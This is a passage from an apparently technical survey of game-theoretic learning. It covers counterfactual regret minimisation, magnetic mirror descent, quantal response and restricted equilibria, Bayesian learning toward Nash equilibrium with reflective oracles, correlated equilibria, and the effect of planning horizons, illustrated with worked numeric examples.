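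When we add the two equations, u cancels, and r₁ + r₂ is exactly twice the exploitability of the average strategies. If both average regrets shrink to zero, as they do under regret matching, the average strategies approach an equilibrium, although the players' current strategies may not converge. In a general-sum game, where one player's gain is not the other's loss, u would not cancel.

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduces counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which extends regret matching to games such as poker. Poker has too many strategies to apply regret matching to whole strategies, so CFR keeps separate regrets for each information state, a set of situations that the player can't tell apart.

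Take a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in 1 and receives one card. A player holding the queen faces a bet of 1 and has to call or fold. Folding loses 1, while calling loses 2 to a king and wins 2 from a jack. Suppose the opponent always bets with a king and bets half the time with a jack. Each of the two possible deals has a probability of 1/6, so CFR gives the king a weight of 1/6 and the jack a weight of 1/12:

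- calling is worth −2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/12 = −1/6;
- folding is worth −1 × (1/6 + 1/12) = −1/4.

A player who has been folding therefore adds 1/12 to its regret for not calling. If the opponent bluffed with only a third of its jacks, calling and folding would have equal value, and the player would add nothing to that regret.

The weights include the probabilities of the deal and of the opponent's actions, but leave out the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to this situation. If they included it, a player who had stopped entering some situation would record no regret there and would never reconsider. Zinkevich and colleagues show that a player who minimises these separate regrets also minimises its regret for the whole game, so self-play can compute an equilibrium.

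CFR usually converges faster than fictitious play or double oracle, and many researchers regard it as the best method for games small enough to store in a table. It is harder to combine with neural networks. The most direct way estimates regrets from sampled games and reweights each sample according to its probability, which makes the estimates very noisy in long games. CFR also produces its equilibrium as an average over all the strategies the players have used, so a designer who wants a single network has to recover that average.

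### Holding a policy near a reference point

Policy gradient methods change a policy directly, a little at a time, in whatever direction increases its expected payoff. Used naively in self-play, they tend to cycle or diverge. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, prevent this with a method called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player replaces its policy π_t with

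π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises Σ π(a) q_t(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t), summing over a

KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log [π(a)/ρ(a)], which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. Each term has a separate role:

- Σ π(a) q_t(a) is the expected payoff, where q_t(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy.
- α KL(π, ρ) penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet. If the magnet gives every action the same probability, this term rewards randomness.
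- (1/η) KL(π, π_t) penalises distance from the current policy, so a small η keeps the step small.

With a finite set of actions, the solution has a simple form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) ρ(a)^(αη) e^(ηq_t(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move equally often, while its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is worth 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so a best response would play paper every time. One step with a uniform magnet and α = η = 1 raises the probability of paper only from 33% to 38%. If the opponent never changed, the probability would settle at 42% after repeated steps, or at 92% with α = 0.1.

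Sokota and colleagues prove that when both players use this method in a zero-sum game with a payoff table, the players' current policies converge without averaging. The proof requires η to be at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. The bound on the remaining distance then shrinks by a factor of 1 + αη at each step, so it shrinks slowly when the magnet is weak. With payoffs up to 1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves about every 70 steps at α = 0.1 and about every 6,900 steps at α = 0.01. With α = 0, one standard version of the method cycles or diverges however small the steps are.

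Rudolph and colleagues note that ordinary policy gradient methods, such as the proximal policy optimisation used in some of the pricing experiments, also have parts that raise the expected payoff, encourage randomness and limit each step. They suspected that these methods had done poorly in earlier comparisons because researchers had not tuned them well, and they list too little randomness as one of several possible reasons. In their experiments, the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did no better than the ordinary ones.

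### Equilibrium among players who make mistakes

Magnetic mirror descent uses a magnet to make the policies converge, but the magnet also changes the point they converge to. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed magnet and a positive α, the method approaches a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, so some exploitability generally remains.

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its most common form, each player chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(q(a)/α), where q(a) is the action's expected payoff given how the others really behave, mistakes included. Players can make any mistake, but they make costly ones less often. As α approaches zero, their choices become exact best responses, and as α grows they become random. In the smuggling game, solving the two equations numerically gives the following results:

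| α | Smuggler takes the coast | Guard watches the coast | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the smuggler's column, the probability of taking the coast road rises slightly above 0.50 at α = 1 before falling to 0.33. It rises at first because the coast road is worth twice as much to the smuggler as the mountain road, and the guard doesn't yet watch it often enough to offset that advantage.

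In a game with several moves, the result also depends on what counts as a choice. Suppose a player can either stop or continue and then pick one of two buttons, and every outcome has the same payoff. The player stops half the time if they randomise evenly at each decision, but only a third of the time if they randomise evenly over complete plans, because two of the three plans begin with continuing. Sokota and colleagues treat these as separate solution concepts, and a modeller has to choose one before α has a definite meaning.

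The drones described earlier seek an equilibrium of the same kind, with β in place of 1/α and the default policy as the magnet. Xu and colleagues derive the drones' formula from a limit on computation, by capping how many bits each drone's policy can diverge from its default. They also assume for simplicity that the game has one equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for drones that meet in the middle, since they could all pass on the right or all on the left.

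Quantal response equilibrium allows players to make mistakes in choosing but assumes that their expectations about one another are correct. A level-k player chooses the best response to its forecast of what others will do, but that forecast is usually wrong. Neither model includes both kinds of error.

### When a limited player has no equilibrium

The players in a quantal response equilibrium can still use any policy that mixes all their actions, but many bounded agents can't. Bowling and Veloso define a restricted equilibrium as a set of policies in which no player can gain by switching to another policy available to it. Such an equilibrium may not exist. If two players of rock-paper-scissors can't randomise, they have nine possible pairs of strategies, and in each pair at least one player would gain by switching. Standard Q-learners learn deterministic policies, so in games like this they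 can't settle on a pair of best responses.

An equilibrium can still exist under milder restrictions. Suppose the column player must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the rest freely between rock and scissors. In the restricted equilibrium, it plays rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6, while the row player plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The row player earns 1/6 per round on average, compared with zero in the ordinary game. Bowling and Veloso tested two learning programs under this kind of restriction, and they converged to the restricted equilibrium even though the unrestricted program was given no information about its opponent's restriction.

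In a single-round game, a restricted equilibrium always exists if each player can use any mixture of the policies available to it. Bowling and Veloso show that this condition does not guarantee a restricted equilibrium when there are several states. In their counterexample, each player must use the same probabilities in every state. The column player first chooses left or right, which usually takes the players to the corresponding one of two further states, where both act again.

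A column player who always chooses left or always chooses right acts consistently, but one who mixes may go left and then right, which lowers its payoff in this game. Its best response is therefore never a mixture, even when always going left and always going right are equally good. But whichever of these the column player chooses, the row player has a reply that makes the column player want to switch, so the game has no equilibrium. Without the restriction, the same game has one.

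Bowling and Veloso also identify cases in which an equilibrium still exists. One is a discounted game in which each player can adjust its action probabilities in any state without affecting those in other states. They give the example of robots that make decisions only where hallways meet and follow fixed routines in between. Another is a team with a single reward function, since the team's best available joint policy is an equilibrium. Most methods for making large problems manageable do not meet the first condition. An agent that merges similar states, or computes its policy from a small set of shared parameters, cannot change what it does in one state without changing what it does in others.

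Even without an equilibrium, a limited player in a zero-sum game can still look for the policy with the best worst case among those available to it. But the policies the two players choose this way may no longer be best responses to each other. Learning programs that repeatedly switch to best responses will then keep changing their policies.

In a zero-sum game, a restriction can never raise a player's own value. Bowling and Veloso give the example of a general who divides four regiments between two battlefields against an opponent with three. The general's average payoff drops from 14/9 to 0 if chance places two of the four regiments. But the learning programs also converged several times faster under this restriction, because the general had fewer options to evaluate. In a general-sum game, a restriction may be an advantage. In the concert game, a row player who can choose only Bach will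 earn 2 if the column player knows this.

### One formula for allies, chance and adversaries

A planner that looks several moves ahead has to decide how to value each point at which something other than itself determines what happens next. If it expects an ally, it can take the best outcome, and if it expects an adversary, the worst. For chance it takes the average. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, replace the three rules with one formula:

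F = (1/b) log Σ Q(x) e^(bU(x)), summing over x

Q(x) is the default probability of outcome x, U(x) is its utility to the planner, and b is a number that can be positive or negative. At b = 0 the formula is undefined, but as b approaches 0 its value approaches the ordinary average. For equally likely payoffs of 0 and 10, it gives

| b | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 3.8 |
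| −1 | 0.7 |

The value approaches the maximum of 10 as b goes to infinity and the minimum of 0 as b goes to negative infinity. A planner with a safe alternative worth 4 would refuse the uncertain option once b fell below about −0.08. The effect of a given b depends on the units of the payoffs, so a planner that measured payoffs in units a tenth as large would have to divide b by ten to behave the same way.

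The formula comes from the same trade-off as the magnet. Whatever determines the outcome starts from the default probabilities Q and changes them to P, and F is the best achievable value of

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/b) KL(P, Q)

if b is positive, or the lowest achievable value if b is negative. The resulting probabilities are proportional to Q(x) e^(bU(x)). A b near zero makes any change from Q very costly, so the outcome stays close to chance.

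At points where the planner chooses, b measures how much it can search. Ortega and colleagues describe a planner that draws options at random from Q and accepts each one with probability e^(b(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest attainable utility. If the options' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a planner with b = 10 examines about ten options on average and gets an average utility of 0.90. With b = 100, it examines about a hundred and gets 0.99. These figures are the same for a thousand options as for a billion if their utilities have the same spread.

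Each point in a decision tree can have its own b, so a single tree can contain a limited planner, a friendly partner, dice and a half-hearted opponent. Ortega and colleagues also use a negative b to represent distrust of a model. Suppose a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either a box with 50 black and 50 white balls or a box with 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the known box whichever colour wins, although no single set of probabilities for the unknown box can justify both choices. If winning is worth 1 and every mixture of colours is equally likely by default, setting b = −1 for the unknown mixture gives a bet on either colour a value of 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the known box.

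The formula is less complete as a model of opponents. It contains only the planner's utilities, so the other agent can want to help or hurt the planner but has no aims of its own. The column player in the concert game instead wants to meet the row player, preferably at the Stravinsky concert, and the planner could imitate that only by choosing b separately for each situation. The formula also assumes that the planner moves first and the other agent responds to that move. In rock-paper-scissors, an adversary who sees the planner's move always wins, so a strongly negative b makes every move worth about −1. The equilibrium value is 0 because a real opponent has to choose without seeing the planner's move.

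An observer also cannot recover b from choices alone. Ortega and colleagues show how to convert any such problem into an equivalent one with a different b by changing the utilities. An ally with b = 1 choosing between outcomes worth 0 and 10 to the planner behaves exactly like an adversary with b = −1 choosing between the same outcomes worth 18.6 and 8.6. The planner values both situations at 9.3 overall. To tell whether a planner treats somebody as a friend or an enemy, an observer therefore needs independent evidence of what the planner wants.

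## When learning about others leads to equilibrium

Kadane and Larkey advised players to rely on their own probabilities, while Harsanyi wanted those probabilities to come from equilibrium reasoning. If the same players meet many times, both approaches may lead to the same behaviour. Each player can start with its own beliefs about the others, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to those beliefs, without computing an equilibrium. If the beliefs become accurate, every player will be best-responding to what the others actually do, as in a Nash equilibrium.

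### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players in infinitely repeated games learn to play close to an equilibrium under one main condition. Each player's prior must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The players also discount the future, know their own payoffs, see all past moves and treat the others' strategies as independent of one another, but they don't need to know the others' payoffs. Their forecasts eventually become accurate, and from some point on they play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

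A short calculation shows why a tiny probability is enough. Suppose the opponent never randomises, and the player's prior gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of 0.001. Then the product of the probabilities the player gave to the opponent's actual moves can never fall below 0.001. Each time the player gives the actual move a probability below one half, the product falls by more than half. This can happen at most nine times, because ten halvings would take the product below 0.001.

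A similar bound holds when opponents randomise. With two actions and the same prior, the forecast differs from the true probability by more than 0.1 in at most about 345 rounds on average, though those rounds can come late.

A player can accurately forecast what will happen without knowing what would happen if it acted differently. For example, the agent that always defected against tit-for-tat never learned that its opponent would have responded to cooperation by cooperating. If that opponent had also defected in the first round, a forecast that it would always defect would have been right every time.

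The two strategies would not be a Nash equilibrium, since at γ = 0.9 the agent would earn more by cooperating, but they would produce the same moves as an equilibrium in which both players always defect. The last step of the proof generalises this by keeping the moves that occur and replacing the responses that never occur with the ones the player expected. The theorem is therefore about the moves an observer would see, and the underlying strategies may be further from equilibrium.

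*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Kalai and Lehrer's work in which each player of the prisoner's dilemma considers only variants of the grim strategy. Some variants cooperate until a certain round and then defect, and one cooperates indefinitely. All of them respond to any defection by defecting forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives these variants, one of them is a best response, so the grain of truth is guaranteed as long as every variant gets some weight.

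At γ = 0.9, a player does best to keep cooperating if the probability that its opponent is about to defect always stays below about 32%. Two trusting players cooperate forever, but if either player is suspicious enough, it eventually defects, and both defect from then on. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, so learning leads to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the better one.

The condition is sufficient for accurate forecasts but not always necessary. For example, a player who initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely assigns zero probability to the coin's exact bias, but its forecasts still converge to the right value. The infinite horizon matters more, because in a long but finite repeated game the same condition doesn't guarantee even approximate equilibrium play.

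### Learning and optimising in conflict

Grim strategies meet the condition because the best responses belong to the same family as the strategies the players expect. Such a family is much harder to find for matching pennies. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium of the single-round game, both players choose each side half the time.

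Suppose two short-sighted players repeatedly play matching pennies, and each believes that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias every round. Unless a player's estimate of the probability of heads is exactly one half, its best response is to show one particular side for certain. Neither player is therefore tossing a coin, and both priors exclude the other player's actual strategy. This is essentially fictitious play, and the frequencies of heads approach one half, as they would in equilibrium. The players' forecasts also approach one half, but the real probability of heads in any round is 0 or 1, so neither player ever learns to predict the other.

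A wider prior doesn't solve the problem, because no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent that shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round. The players' priors therefore have to leave out some strategies, and it is hard to do this without assuming the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

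*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, players with suitably unprejudiced beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't use. The set of expected strategies must be "neutral". For example, if it contains a strategy, it must also contain the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. It must also treat the two players alike and, for every randomising strategy, include a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising one might make. The set of strategies that remember only the last three rounds is neutral, and so is the set of all strategies a computer program can carry out.

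The proof for matching pennies starts by assuming that some deterministic strategy s in player 1's set is a best response to player 1's beliefs. Player 2's set then contains a strategy that anticipates s and wins every round. If player 1 could learn to predict that strategy, it would come to expect s to lose every round, so s would no longer be a best response. Player 1 therefore either can't learn to predict every strategy in player 2's set or has no best response in its own. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixed strategy is a best response only if every deterministic strategy it mixes over is one too.

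For example, a player can hold beliefs that let it learn to predict any opponent with a three-round memory. But to use what it has learned, it needs a strategy that depends on more than three rounds of history, which is outside the set its opponent was prepared to predict.

Nachbar adds that players don't necessarily fail to learn, and that he doesn't show failure to be likely. He later extended the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This makes sense because being predictable helps a player in a coordination game, rather than hurting it as in matching pennies.

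### Payoffs that only one player knows

Foster and Young (2001) reach a negative result in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* without restricting the players' beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are things like an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither player knows how much the other likes them.

Suppose player A gets 1 from matching on heads, 1.3 from matching on tails, and nothing otherwise. If A cares about only the current round, it is indifferent between the two sides only when B shows heads with probability 13/23, or about 0.565. If A forecasts that B will show heads with probability 0.57, A's expected payoff is 0.57 from heads and 0.559 from tails, so a strictly rational A shows heads with certainty.

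Only finitely many histories are possible after any given number of rounds, so A's learning rule can produce only finitely many forecasts. If A's utilities come from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts makes A exactly indifferent is zero. A therefore almost surely never randomises, and neither does B. If both forecast well, each would be nearly certain of the other's move, but whichever sides they showed, one of them would want to switch. So in every round, at least one player must be forecasting badly.

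Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, whatever learning rules the players use. They also point out that average behaviour may still look like an equilibrium to an outsider.

But this argument depends on players optimising perfectly. Players who choose almost at random between nearly equally good actions, as in a quantal response equilibrium, can randomise without being exactly indifferent. A small change in a player's forecast then only slightly changes its probability of choosing each action. Agents that optimise less exactly may therefore find it easier to predict one another.

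### Programs that consult the same oracle

A different obstacle arises when the players are programs that try to predict each other by simulation. Player 1 simulates player 2, which simulates player 1, and so on, so neither simulation finishes. Finite nesting stops this regress at a chosen level, but then no agent can represent an opponent as sophisticated as itself.

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed another solution, the reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input, a possible output and a probability p. It answers yes if the program produces that output with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random. The program can itself consult the same oracle.

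The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle on whether it will show heads with probability above one half, then show tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Either answer, if given with certainty, would be false. The oracle can be consistent only by returning yes half of the time, so that the program shows heads with probability exactly one half.

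Wyeth and colleagues explain how a player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the actions, scaled between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs "first" with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. If the values are equal, the oracle can answer at random, which makes the player's choice random.

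Some programs run forever without producing output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to possible outputs, which turns every program into a complete strategy. A player can then have a prior over all programs that use the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, proves that a best response to such a prior is also a program that uses the oracle. Each player therefore gives some probability to opponents who reason as it does.

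Wyeth and colleagues use this to construct players who meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, something they say the 2016 paper had not fully proved. When the payoffs of the repeated game are known and computable, these players' play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

A second theorem covers unknown games, where purely Bayesian players may never learn enough because they consider experiments too dangerous. The players use Thompson sampling instead. Each player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment. It draws again once the total discount weight of the remaining rounds has fallen to a small fraction ε of its value at the last draw. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this takes 44 rounds. As ε shrinks over time, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best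 response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

These results avoid Nachbar's theorem because the set of strategies isn't neutral in his sense. It includes some randomising strategies for which no deterministic strategy in the set always chooses moves they might make. The results avoid Foster and Young's theorem because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value through its choices about programs that never finish.

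No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach the right answers by repeatedly revising its own. Similarly, a program can try to determine whether another program ever stops by answering "no" until it sees that program stop. Its answer will eventually be right, but while it is still "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change. The solution therefore shows that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but it doesn't give bounded agents a method they could use.

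All the players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Reflective oracles can differ in how they treat ties and programs that never halt. Sharing one is therefore a form of coordination before the game starts, which players seemed to need, given Nachbar's argument.

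### Cheaper hypotheses and self-prediction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent considers hypotheses that an efficient program can compute, each of which promises a reward. It has to test every hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards.

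For example, suppose the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 5 for defecting will fail its tests, because the copy defects at the same time and both get 1. A hypothesis that predicts 3 for cooperating will be accurate, because the copy cooperates too. The agent can learn that cooperating yields more without simulating its opponent.

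This approach assumes much less computation than one that uses an oracle, but it allows more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about which strategies several such agents can converge to, so this kind of rationality alone does not determine a single equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to idealised agents, which here predict their own actions as well as their observations. The agents start with a Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate this prior exactly. The paper proves that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another, with no limit on the depth of "I think that you think" reasoning, and that self-prediction makes new kinds of cooperation possible.

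A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how that could happen. An agent that is unsure what it will do, and believes its opponent runs a similar program, may treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. If it thinks their moves will match with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5 − 4c, so cooperating is better when c exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). Mutual cooperation in one round is never a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed fixed. Accurate mutual prediction therefore leads to Nash equilibrium only if the players treat their choices as independent.

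### Beliefs that experience doesn't correct

The defector whose opponent would have cooperated in return was in what Fudenberg and Levine called a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

In some games, even the observed moves of a self-confirming equilibrium differ from those of any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two business partners each earn 1 if their firm continues. Either can end it by going to court, where a judge who doesn't know which of them brought the case will award 3 to one and nothing to the other. Each expects the judge to favour the other, so neither goes to court, and neither learns whom the judge would favour. If the judge would favour the first partner with probability p, going to court is worth 3p to the first and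 3(1 − p) to the second. These amounts add up to 3, so at least one is more than 1, and if both partners knew p, at least one would go to court.

Kalai and Lehrer assume that everyone sees all moves, which excludes this situation. A judge who knew which partner had brought the case could rule against that partner, and it would then be an equilibrium for both to keep the firm going.

Some agents can't reach the right belief even with unlimited data, because the true model isn't among those they consider. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, introduced by Esponda and Pouzo, each player best-responds to whichever of the models it considers best fits the data that everyone's actual behaviour produces. The best-fitting model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

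Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each firm leaves the rival out of its model and assumes that it sells a − p units, where a is an unknown constant. A firm might believe this because the two prices had always moved together in the past. When both firms charge the same price p, each sells 12 − p units, so the best fit is a = 12. The best price under that model is 6, and each firm earns 36.

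This happens to be the price that would maximise their joint profit, while the Nash equilibrium price is 4 and yields 32 each. Neither firm is threatening the other. A firm that cut its price to 4.5 would earn 40.5, but its model predicts only 33.75, so it has no reason to make the cut.

In this example the wrong model fits the observed sales perfectly, but a Berk–Nash equilibrium doesn't require a perfect fit. A matching-pennies player might believe that its opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, when the opponent actually alternates between heads and tails. The best-fitting bias is one half, which makes heads and tails look equally good in every round. A player whose model included the opponent's last move would win every time.

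### Learning without beliefs

A learner can also reduce its regret for past actions without modeling its opponents. If every player does this, the limit is usually a correlated equilibrium (which Aumann introduced in the 1970s) or something weaker.

In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In the concert game, a public coin toss could send both players to Bach or both to Stravinsky. Each would earn 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 when they randomise separately. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

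For every recommended action a and every alternative b, a correlated equilibrium must satisfy

Σ P(a, c) [ u(b, c) − u(a, c) ] ≤ 0, summing over c

where c stands for the other players' actions, P is the probability of a joint recommendation, and u is the player's payoff. Now let P be the fraction of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. The sum is then the average amount per round that the player would have gained by playing b every time it played a. If each player learns in a way that pushes this regret to zero or below for every pair of actions, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A variant of regret matching does this, and the proof needs nothing more than the definition.

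The learners need no prior and no knowledge of one another's payoffs. Linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium from a payoff table in polynomial time, even in general-sum games, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This makes correlated equilibrium a more realistic prediction than Nash equilibrium for agents with little computing power, though the record of play may keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria instead of settling on one.

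Many learners reduce only the simpler kind of regret, which compares their results with always playing one fixed action. Their joint play approaches a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria. For example, suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors never tie, and the other six outcomes are equally common. Each player averages zero, and no fixed move would have done better. But when a player chose rock, its opponent chose paper half the time and scissors half the time, so switching to scissors in those rounds would have gained 1/2 on average. Each player still chooses each move a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, so an observer could detect the difference only by looking at both players' moves together.

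## Planning over a shorter or coarser future

An agent that predicts the other players perfectly still has to work out what its own choices lead to. It can simplify this problem, for example by looking only a few steps ahead, giving less weight to distant rewards, treating similar states as one, or planning in units larger than a single action. In a single-agent problem, these shortcuts often make decisions only slightly worse. In a game with hidden information, though, looking only a few steps ahead can leave the agent with no basis for choosing.

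### Looking two rounds ahead

Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 against a tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate. If the agent looks one round ahead, it compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, so it defects. If it looks two rounds ahead, it also accounts for the opponent's response. By cooperating now, it can defect in the next round for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. If it defects now, the opponent will defect next, and the agent can get at most 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. It therefore cooperates now.

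| Rounds of lookahead | Best total after cooperating now | Best total after defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 9.05 |
| No limit | 30 | 29.3 |

The two-round plan is to cooperate once and then defect. An agent that replans every round never defects, because each time the opponent is about to cooperate and the same comparison favours cooperating. Its discounted total is 30, as much as an agent with an unlimited horizon gets. If it carried out both moves before replanning, it would receive 3, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a discounted total of 26.7. The last steps of a truncated plan are the least reliable, because the agent chose them without considering what comes after.

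Planning two rounds ahead isn't enough at some discount factors. At γ = 0.6, the best policy is to alternate, starting with a defection, which earns 7.8. The two-round planner calculates 6 for cooperating now and 5.6 for defecting, so it cooperates every time and earns 7.5.

Replanning also protects the agent against errors in its model, since each new plan starts from what the agent has just observed. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a planner with a learned model at different horizons in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in all four. Looking further ahead exposed the planner to more of its model's accumulated errors. At 20 steps, the planner received 9% to 86% less reward than at its usual horizon in three of the tasks, while using 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation.

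### What a leaf value has to get right

The one-round agent defects because it counts everything after the current round as zero. It could instead use a leaf value, which is an estimate of the value of everything after the point where the search stops. Against tit-for-tat, the true values are 30 if the opponent is about to cooperate and 27 if it is about to defect. With these as leaf values, one round of lookahead gives 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 for cooperating and 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. The leaf values don't have to be accurate, because the agent cooperates whenever the first exceeds the second by more than 2.3.

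A general bound on the loss follows from the same reasoning. Suppose every leaf value is within ε of the truth and the search stops after h steps. Discounting reduces the error in the estimated value of each action to at most γ^h ε. The agent might overestimate a bad action by that much and underestimate the best action by the same amount, so one choice can cost up to 2γ^h ε. If it replans and makes such a mistake at every step, its total loss is at most

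2γ^h ε / (1 − γ)

In the running example, adding the same constant to every leaf changes no decision, so leaf values of zero lead to the same decisions as leaf values of 28.5, which are off by only 1.5. The bound on the loss is therefore 27 for one round of lookahead and 24.3 for two. Measured from a round in which the opponent is about to cooperate, the actual losses are 16 and 0. Two rounds of lookahead are enough, but the bound guarantees a loss below 1 only from 33 rounds on.

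The distant future can also matter less without discounting. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that maximise their average reward. The error at the edge of the search shrinks by a fixed factor with each additional block of steps, provided that the state of the process depends less and less on where it started.

A good estimate of the value at the end of a search can make a long search unnecessary. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the rewards over a few steps and then uses a learned estimate of the long-term value. In one control task, planning five steps ahead earned much more reward than planning one step ahead, and a safety backup had to take over much less often. Planning nine steps ahead eventually performed as well as planning five.

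The loss from planning over a short horizon also depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate. One measure is the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. Against tit-for-tat it is 2/3, so an agent whose true discount factor is 0.9 loses nothing by planning with 0.7. If it plans with 0.6, it alternates between defecting and cooperating and earns 26.3 instead of 30. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make this threshold very high for a whole problem, and suggests using different discount factors in different states.

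### Why a shorter horizon can be better

Suppose a machine pays 1 a day and has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each day. An agent has watched it for ten days without a breakdown, which happens about 35% of the time, and concludes that it never breaks. With γ = 0.99, the agent values the machine at 100 instead of its true value of 9.2, so it refuses an offer of 15. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 makes the same mistake about breakdowns, but it values the machine at 2 instead of 1.8, so it accepts the offer. However, it would also accept 15 if the machine did last forever and was worth 100 at γ = 0.99.

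*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as a form of overfitting. A very flexible curve can fit the noise in a small sample and then predict new data badly. A long horizon gives a planner similar flexibility. At γ = 0, the only optimal policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties), whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and those that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal once γ is close enough to 1. A planner with a short horizon chooses from fewer policies, so it is less likely to pick one that looks good only because of sampling errors.

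Their bound on the loss contains both effects. Let γ_eval be the discount factor that the agent really cares about, γ the one it plans with, and x = 1/(1 − γ) its effective horizon. If the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, then with probability 1 − δ its loss is at most

R [ 1/(1 − γ_eval) − x + 2x²s ], where s = √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

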